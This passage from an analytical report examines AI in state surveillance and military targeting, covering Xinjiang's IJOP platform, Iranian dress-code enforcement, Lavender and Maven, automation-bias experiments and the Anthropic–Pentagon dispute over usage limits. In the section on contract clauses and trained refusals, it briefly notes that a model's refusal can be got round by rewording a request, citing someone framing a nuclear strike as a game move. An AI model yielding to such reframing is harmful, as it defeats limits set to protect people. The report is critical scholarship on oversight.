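A government that faces real attackers can also end up detaining mostly harmless people, depending on how it weighs its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person belongs to the category officials are seeking, C_FP the cost they assign to a wrongful flag, and C_FN the cost they assign to a miss. Flagging the person has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and not flagging them has an average cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

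(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

or, rearranged, when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the same threshold as the drone tool's, except that a penalty for missing someone replaces the reward for a correct mark. The legal maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers corresponds to counting a wrongful detention as 10 (C_FP) and a miss as 1 (C_FN), which gives a threshold of 91%. If a wrongful detention counts as 1 and a miss as 99, the system flags everyone above 1%.

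If 10,000 people each have a 2% chance of planning an attack, detaining them all means locking up 9,800 harmless people, while detaining nobody means missing 200 attackers. A system that assigns 1 penalty point for each harmless person detained and 99 for each attacker missed would score mass detention at 9,800 points and detaining nobody at 19,800. It will therefore recommend mass detention, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It will also flag a whole district if officials believe that 2% of its residents are dangerous and have no evidence about any of them individually.

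The formula also counts a miss as a harm. That may be right when police are looking for bombers, but when they are looking for worshippers, a miss is someone who prays in peace, so no positive value of C_FN is defensible.

### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data on residents of Xinjiang, the home of most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, and sends police the names of those it flags. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. The most detailed account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. They had no password to log in, so they could read the app's menus, forms and source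 code but not the central system's calculations.

Officials use the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account and relatives. The platform adds data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, and from devices that detect nearby phones. It links these records to national identity numbers, so one person can be traced across all of them.

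Many of the rules are simple. The app prompts an officer to investigate if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, or if someone uses an unusual amount of electricity, stays abroad "too long", leaves their registered area, or has a phone that disappears from the network. Officials must also log whether people use any of 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, and whether they belong to one of 36 "person types". "Not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" also counts as suspicious behaviour.

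The rules together match many people, even though each may match only a few. If 20 independent rules each match 2% of harmless residents, about 33% of harmless residents will match at least one. Rules about relatives widen the search further. The app treats people as problematic if a relative has a new phone number, has left the country or has recently entered a detention centre. Each detention can therefore lead to new investigations in the same family.

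A match at a checkpoint can come with an order to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Human Rights Watch could not see how the central system chose between these orders. In other cases, an officer questions the person and reports whether they seem suspicious. The app scores officials on how well they complete these tasks. People have no formal way to find out what information the platform holds about them.

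A woman the organisation calls Aylin said that police phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her number. Frightened by the call, her mother bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card, which created the kind of mismatch the platform checks for. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

It is unclear how much of this is artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to work by if-then rules and might be less sophisticated than officials claimed. ICIJ says the platform uses AI to select people for detention, and quotes an expert who called it a "cybernetic brain". The app supports the simpler description, but the central system could still use machine learning. The distinction makes little difference to the people detained, because simple rules can carry out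 a wrongful goal effectively.

### From flag to detention

How often did a flag lead to detention? Leaked government bulletins, which ICIJ published in 2019 as part of the China Cables, give an answer for one week. According to the Xinjiang Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform sent the names of 24,412 suspicious people to local governments in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June:

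| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not covered by these totals | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant detention in the camps. A leaked manual for running them, dated November 2017, calls for guard posts, double-locked dormitory doors and a minimum stay of one year, though some former detainees reported earlier releases.

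Officials locked up 87% of the people flagged, not counting those they could not detain for the time being. At most 419 people, fewer than 2% of everyone flagged, escaped both detention and surveillance. Had officers seriously investigated thousands of people over phone accounts and travel, they would probably have cleared far more. The figures cover a single week early in the campaign, and the bulletin's breakdown by prefecture does not fully add up, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total number of detainees.

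The Command also explained why officials had failed to process some names. Some people had moved away, some had died and other people were using their documents, and public officials and students were "difficult to handle". It told local governments to treat anyone who was hard to check as a "risk within risks". In the formula's terms, missing information raised a person's estimated *p*, which is the opposite of what a presumption of innocence would require.

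Other bulletins give examples of the searches. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times on one identity card. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and then applied for a Chinese visa. Many of these people probably had ordinary reasons, such as a poor phone contract or relatives to visit.

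The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every official template he had seen.

### The Aksu list

The bulletins give totals but no reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that lists reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people, usually in a sentence or two. The reasons include studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, having too many children, using a file-sharing app, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "generally untrustworthy". Officials detained one man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

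The authorities detained a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" after the platform recorded that she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Researchers called the number and reached her sister.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. The others, about 40 people in 2,000 (2%), were listed for their own offence of downloading or sharing "terrorist" or "extremist" material, which the list does not describe.

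An anonymous source gave the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia, and the checks on it are good but incomplete. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and 14 of its 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to WeChat accounts, most apparently belonging to Uyghurs from Aksu. Searches for court verdicts on 20 people listed as convicted found none, though the public database has large gaps. The list covers only detainees from one part of one prefecture, so it cannot show how many others officials flagged and released.

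An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every area later received arrest quotas, "and so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. As with the daily target quotas in Gaza, a required number of names replaced the threshold. The same official said that his colleagues later stopped investigating properly, asking leading questions, such as whether a man had been working in his fields, and recording that all was well. Because they were overworked, and perhaps because of conscience, they spared some people whom more diligent police would have detained.

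### China's justification

China presents the campaign as counter-terrorism. The State Council Information Office's *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019) defends a policy of putting prevention first. China's embassy in London described the camps as vocational centres whose trainees could go home regularly, and said Xinjiang had seen no terrorist incident in the three years since the measures began. China Daily's *Does Xinjiang conduct large-scale surveillance on local ethnic minorities?* says that the cameras are lawful, that Britain and the United States also use such technology widely, and that the measures target no ethnic group.

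Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several cities from 2013. But security forces changed many things at once, so a period without attacks cannot show that the platform prevented any. It also doesn't explain why officials needed to detain people over a sister's phone calls. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism did not appear to be a central goal of the system.

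The claim about ethnicity is partly right about the rules, since most of them do not mention religion or ethnicity, but it fits the results less well. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, while Uyghurs make up 80% of the area's residents. If detention had fallen equally on all groups, about 400 of 2,000 detainees would have come from other groups. A separate list for other residents could explain their absence, but nobody has produced one.

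If the Xinjiang platform had worked exactly as specified, with perfect data, it would still have found people who prayed, travelled or phoned abroad, and the officials who ran the campaign had asked for such people. The goal was therefore wrongful, although no international court has ruled on whether the campaign meets the legal definition of persecution. China does not belong to the International Criminal Court.

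According to Human Rights Watch, officials have since also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and to choose Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. In January 2020 CETC also had a contract worth nearly $43 million for a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of a region with many Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the police there use it.

### Iran's dress rules

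Other governments use similar tools, but the scale, purposes and legal safeguards differ, so similar technology does not make the cases equivalent.

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, and its enforcement shows that such a policy needs little AI. Approved users of a police app called Nazer can report women with uncovered hair in vehicles, entering the place, date, time and number plate (AccessWDUN, 2025). Al-Monitor (2025) reports that an update in September 2024 extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, and that the authorities were still confiscating women's cars. Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* reports that police in a 2025 campaign relied on number plates, ownership records, mobile data and civil registries instead of face scans. Because a number plate identifies a car, the warning or fine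 may go to the car's owner, such as the woman's father or employer.

Iran also has more advanced tools. A university in Tehran installed facial recognition at its gate to find women with uncovered hair. Mediafax's *Recunoaștere facială rusească*, summarising an investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories, reports that the state bought FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition program, through intermediary companies. An Iranian surveillance researcher quoted in the article said the authorities can now record a protest, identify people from the footage and arrest them later. The purchase does not show that police use FindFace to enforce the dress code.

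A UN fact-finding mission examined these methods in March 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN warning on situation in Iran* (2025) reports that the mission also found crimes against humanity in the repression of the protests that began in September 2022, after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police. That finding concerns the wider crackdown, not just the app. According to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*, the fact-finding mission said the state presents reporting on women as a civic responsibility, and Iran's UN mission did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Hardliners in Iran defend enforcement on legal and religious grounds.

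The main limit on enforcement seems to be political. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reported that by June 2026 the patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was common, although the law remained. Stephen's *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* attributes the restraint to fear of new protests during the war. The restraint may not last. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* reported a new "moral security" court and the return of some morality police, though in September Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) described the government as still hesitant. None of these accounts attributes the change in enforcement to changes in the software. As long as the registries exist, officials could resume mass penalties without building new systems.

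### Facial recognition in the West Bank and Russia

Israel's stated goal in the West Bank is to prevent attacks on Israelis. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that cameras at checkpoints in Hebron compared Palestinians' faces with a military database called Red Wolf, which held only Palestinians. If the system did not recognise someone, a soldier could add them without their consent. A match could lead soldiers to refuse the person passage or detain them. The Washington Post had reported in 2021 that soldiers competed for a prize by photographing the most Palestinians for a related phone app, Blue Wolf. The competition rewarded soldiers for enlarging the database, whether or not this improved security.

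The army told the newspaper that such work was part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. Amnesty International calls the system a tool of apartheid, which Israel rejects. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that Israel's restrictions on Palestinian movement were discriminatory, but it did not rule on facial recognition. Even if Red Wolf identified every face correctly, Palestinians would still have to pass a scan from which Israeli settlers are exempt.

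In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro some days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Russia argued that the police had acted lawfully, but the European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that they had used facial recognition and that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. The court noted that Russian law did not limit the situations in which police could use the technology or the people they could target with it.

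The software had identified the right man, and the violation was in what the police used it for. The judgment had little practical effect in Russia, which had already left the Council of Europe and refuses to carry out the court's recent rulings. Mediafax also reports that the EU has had sanctions on NtechLab, the maker of FindFace, since 2023 for supporting serious human rights violations in Russia.

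### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Most governments try to find and remove people who have no right to stay, and courts generally accept this goal. In the United States, the dispute is mainly about the data immigration officers use, the limits on what they do and the authority they are given. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, said ICE treated a match as definitive and let officers disregard a birth certificate. If so, a citizen whom the app wrongly matched could not correct the mistake on the spot. The government calls the app a lawful way to verify identity. Illinois and Chicago sued over the scans in January 2026.

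The same month, the news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. Its sources include health-programme data. The score is about whether the person lives at the address. An officer who treats it as a measure of how strong the case for deportation is makes the same mistake as one who treats a person's resemblance to a courier as proof that the person is a fighter.

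The goal of one US programme was itself disputed. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search the social media of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. In September 2025 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The government had denied that such a policy existed. The judge did not rule on the software, but a better classifier of political opinions would only have helped officials carry out the policy. Unlike residents of Xinjiang, those affected could challenge the policy before an independent court.

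### What language models have changed

Officials had to fill in forms in the Xinjiang app because simple rules need structured data. A language model can read messages directly. Suppose a police force intercepts 10 million messages a day. People reading 200 an hour would need 50,000 hours to get through them. A model could read them all for $100, assuming 100 tokens (word fragments) per message and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Police can also describe the people they want in a sentence, such as "anyone who seems to resent the government", without listing specific behaviours.

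A model can interpret that sentence in many ways, and if asked to justify a flag, it can give a plausible reason for flagging almost anyone. An officer may find a fluent paragraph more convincing than "links to sensitive countries", even if both are based on the same four phone calls.

The clearest evidence of interest in such systems comes from OpenAI, which in October 2025 described banned accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system, and the user who asked for the proposal may have been trying to win a contract that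 did not yet exist.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored posts about protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models, including Meta's open Llama, so banning the users from ChatGPT would not shut it down. Police used to need staff who could read Uyghur or Tibetan to monitor posts in those languages, which limited surveillance. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese institutions were developing models for minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion expressed in those languages.

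+972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Analysts could ask such a model questions about particular people. One intelligence source said AI already helped to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank, as well as potential attackers. The Israeli army said it uses various methods to thwart terrorism but would not discuss the model.

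These reports show that security agencies want language models and that some are building them. They don't give figures for how many people police have detained because of a language model, or for how often the models misread intercepted communications.

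## How much authority is delegated, and whether human approval checks it

When armies and police forces defend software that flags people or targets, they often point out that a human makes the final decision. How much this protects people depends on what happens if that human does nothing, and on whether they have the time, information and power to say no.

### Recommending, acting unless vetoed, acting alone

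A targeting system can have one of three levels of authority. It may recommend a target and wait for approval, announce an attack and carry it out unless someone stops it, or attack without human involvement. Engineers often describe these as having a human in, on or out of the loop.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers have time to examine 300, chosen at random. They reject 80% of the wrong targets they examine and approve all the right ones.

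| Level of authority | What happens to the 700 unexamined targets | Wrong attacks | Right attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | No attack | 6 | 270 |
| Acts unless vetoed | Attack | 76 | 900 |
| Acts alone | Attack (nobody examines the other 300 either) | 100 | 900 |

The quality of the software and of the reviewers is the same in the first two rows. Replacing approval with a veto adds 70 wrong attacks, because attacks that nobody has reviewed now go ahead. It also adds 630 right ones, which will tempt a commander who is short of reviewers. The commander could instead keep the approval rule and tell reviewers to work more than three times as fast. If they then stop reading the files, the result may be much the same as with a veto, even though keeping the approval rule sounds more cautious.

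*Beyond Killer Robots* found in January 2026 that public support for military AI fell as the level of automation increased, and that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries studied. The study also points out that a person in the loop is enough only if that person can understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

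A recommender gains real authority when reviewers rarely refuse its output. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations and reviewers refuse a share *r* of them, then

share of errors caught ≤ *r* / *e*

A low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether human reviewers are catching errors. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse 1%, at least nine in ten errors get through, even if every refusal is correct. If only 1% are wrong, reviewers with the same refusal rate may be catching every error. Telling these cases apart requires checking a sample of approved targets against separate evidence.

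Reviewers also can judge only what the system shows them. Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. A commander choosing among three options may not know that the software discarded a fourth, less destructive one.

### How long each target gets

With Maven's help, the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one team reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. In general,

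time per target = time available × teams on duty ÷ number of targets

If the 20 teams work 12-hour shifts, only ten are on duty at once and each target gets about 14 minutes. A single lawyer who had to clear every target would have 86 seconds for each, however many analysts there were. Staff can review fixed targets before a campaign starts, and 20 teams working around the clock for five days would have almost two and a half hours for each. CSIS does not report how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, so the pace of the strikes alone cannot show that the review was careless.

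CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because it spares analysts from collecting data. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software took over all the collecting, the same staff could do about 33 times as much analysis. They could study ten times as many targets and spend more than three times as long on each.

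That benefit disappears if the military uses the software to cut staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) compares a 20-person cell using Maven with an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 staff. With a hundredth of the people and the same number of targets, each target would get a third as much analysis as before, even if nobody had to collect data any more. With ten times as many targets, each would get a thirtieth as much as before. Cukor's percentages are rough, and not all of the 2,000 were analysts, but the calculation shows that the same software can make review more or less thorough, depending on staffing.

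The exercises behind the comparison ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. They can test how quickly a cell finds a target and assigns a weapon to it, but they are a poor test of whether 20 people would notice that a building listed as a barracks had become a school.

Army leaders hope firing units can make decisions much faster. Probasco writes that they want these units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, a single 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision if everyone decided separately, or 36 seconds if two people had to agree on each one.

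### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. The Israeli officer known as B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked and handled dozens a day. Common Dreams quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he checked only that the target was a man, usually from the voice. The process also included a separate estimate of civilian harm before any strike.

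If B. handled 60 targets a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total. He could have spent eight minutes on each target in an eight-hour shift. A proper review of all 37,000 people on the reported list, at half an hour each, would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for 100 officers. B. surely had other duties, and a serious file may need far more than half an hour. Still, if his account is right, the number of targets alone did not force him to work so fast, and somebody had decided that a longer check was unnecessary.

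The army describes a much stricter process. According to UPI, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target, in addition to the analyst's independent check. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024, last updated 19 October 2026) says it develops its intelligence tools to make military activity more precise.

These statements mostly set out what the army's rules require, while B. described what he did. Both could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or a wartime order relaxed them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, it attributes how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. It makes this point in a footnote and does not examine the testimony. If this is right,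 the main fault would lie with whoever set the threshold, and a slower reviewer applying the same threshold might have approved many of the same names.

A second approval catches more errors only if it is independent. If the intelligence officer and the commander each independently catch half of the errors, a quarter get through. If the commander simply trusts the intelligence officer, half get through.

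Which question the reviewer answers also matters. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) separates classification (is this person a fighter?) from identification (is the man in this house that person?), using the disputed reports only as an illustration. Soldiers who meet someone face to face usually need to answer only one of these questions, but a system that first rates people and later locates them requires answers to both. Hearing a man's voice doesn't answer either question. A reviewer looking at one name also can't correct an earlier decision about which traits count as signs of a fighter.

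### What experiments on automation bias found

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers know the right answer and can count how often people accept a wrong one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

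When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI, while a lot makes them more discerning. But the figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, little better than chance, so they had good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested.

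Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The gap is encouraging, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people did in practice. Military training may explain it, but the cadets also took the survey three years later than the comparison group, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The cadets were also students, no real lives were at stake, and no superior was demanding more targets.

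Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of good advice a bigger problem than trust in bad advice. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials, which is close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 trials. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

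Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in training. The adviser was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the reassuring label alone increased their trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true.

Better software can also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so 4% of its recommendations are wrong and get through. An update cuts the error rate to 2%, but the reviewers relax and catch only 10% of errors, so 1.8% get through. Fewer errors get through than before, but the reviewers now contribute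 almost nothing. If an army then moves the system to a region where it is wrong 30% of the time, and the reviewers still catch only 10% of errors, 27% of its recommendations are wrong and get through.

Neither aircraft experiment tested advice from a language model. The adviser gave a simple verdict that participants could compare with a picture, whereas a language model can give pages of reasons. Those reasons may help a careful reader find a mistake, but in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were bad at noticing a conversation partner's inaccurate claims. Crootof adds that language models may encourage "moral offloading", in which operators lose their qualms after handing a hard ethical decision to a machine. Officers might therefore accept bad advice from a language model more often than the cadets accepted it in these experiments.

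### Two Patriot shootdowns and a disputed case

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that started with an error in an automated decision aid. Faults in automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friend from foe contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

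The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss shows how little the Patriot crew's approval could do to check the software's decision. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet returned no friendly signal. The crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

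The crew could have refused to fire, but almost everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. And if the classification had been right, hesitating could have killed them.

Accounts conflict over why the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew deferred to it, despite contradictory data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew overruled it. The US investigation found that the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending, which supports Kahn and colleagues on that point. Crootof's account implies that crews should trust such systems less, while Kahn and colleagues' account implies that they should trust them more.

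### When human approval is worth having

Human judgement without AI does not guarantee safety. In October 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. According to Crootof, confirmation bias led the operators in this strike, and in the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, to interpret ambiguous information as evidence that their targets were legitimate. Software that flagged the contradictory evidence might have prevented either attack if the operators had paid attention to the warnings.

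Waiting for approval can also get people killed. If a missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds and the crew needs 40 to approve a shot, they cannot defend the ship in time. People can still exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where the automatic mode may operate, what it may treat as a threat and when to switch it off. This argument for letting a weapon fire without approval is much weaker for a planned attack on a building that will still be there tomorrow, and it does not justify attacking someone's home after a 20-second review.

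Reviewers need more than extra time to catch errors. A reviewer with an hour to assess the school in Minab could still have approved the strike if they had opened only the outdated entry. Wolf also notes that longer reviews reduce the number of targets that the same operators can process, so a commander who wants careful review has to hire more staff or accept fewer attacks.

The power to refuse depends on the organisation as well as the individual. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an operator's automation bias. B.'s account fits this. He seems to have understood that his check added nothing and to have carried on because the army allowed it, so teaching him about automation bias would probably have changed little.

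An officer can sign an approval for a strike without enough time or information to assess it, or without the power to refuse. If the strike is wrongful, investigators can easily identify that officer, while the commander who set the pace and the officials who cut the staff may escape blame. US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this phrase sets no minimum time for review.

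Even a weak human check sometimes works. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship shortly before it was due to start, and some overworked officers in Xinjiang cleared people whom the platform had flagged. These cases are a good reason to keep a person in the process, but planners who assume that every approval catches errors will overestimate how safe the process is and may loosen the software's threshold.

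### Nuclear command

States' clearest promises to keep humans in control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. The US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision itself. Both statements are political declarations, not treaties with inspections.

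A state can promise human control over the final decision and still use AI in the systems that lead up to it. In May 2026 Kahn and colleagues listed nuclear command and control among the areas where militaries were integrating algorithms. The 2022 pledge also covers the information a leader receives. If it covered only the final decision, software could classify a radar signal as an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, and a president with a few minutes to choose would still formally control the decision. Like the Patriot crew, the president might have no other source against which to check the software's assessment.

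In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was under great time pressure, but he had reasons independent of the system to doubt it, and he was free to act on them.

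## Who sets the limits and whom the system obeys

Petrov could act on his doubts because the judgement was his to make. When a language model takes over part of an officer's work, somebody has to decide in advance which requests it should refuse and whose orders it should follow.

### Contract clauses, trained refusals and state rules

Suppose a defence ministry buys a language model to advise the coastal brigade in the earlier example, and the model should never help plan an attack on a hospital. The supplier can forbid this use in the contract or train the model to refuse, and the ministry can make its own rule.

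| Limit | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach or a change |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Supplier and ministry, by agreement | The ministry's staff. The supplier notices only if it can see how they use the model |
| Trained refusal | The developer, or anyone else who holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and can retrain it | Users, when the model refuses. Testers may miss a subtle change |
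| State rule | The official or legislature that made it | Staff who apply it, and the public if the state publishes it |

A contract clause does not change the software. If the brigade breaks the clause, the supplier can object, sue or end the contract, but only if it finds out. A trained refusal works like a soft constraint, because users may get round it by rewording the request, as Touchent did when he presented a nuclear strike as a move in a game. The ministry can add a hard constraint by building a filter that enforces its own rule into the software around the model. But whoever ordered the filter can order its removal, and secrecy rules may stop staff who notice the change from telling anyone.

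Anthropic's usage policy for the version of Claude it made for national security customers was purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. It could change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before use. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a customer, a leak or the news.

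Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that states should own the constraints, the logs and the final approval, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Otherwise a supplier can shape military decisions by changing its policies, updating the model or withdrawing it, even if a human formally approves every action. They offer no experiment, and their design limits the supplier's power over an army without protecting anyone from the army itself. A state-owned filter also cannot make a model perform a task that it has learned to refuse, so the army would need a different model for that task.

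### From two excluded uses to a blacklisting

Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed the use of Claude, the model that analysts query inside Maven, for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

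In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

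The same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports identified as Maduro's capture. The California court's narrower account is that an unnamed Anthropic executive said something about the operation to a software vendor, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

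The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, made the more serious complaint that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the exclusions. If he is right, a commander might have had to call a supplier in the middle of an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

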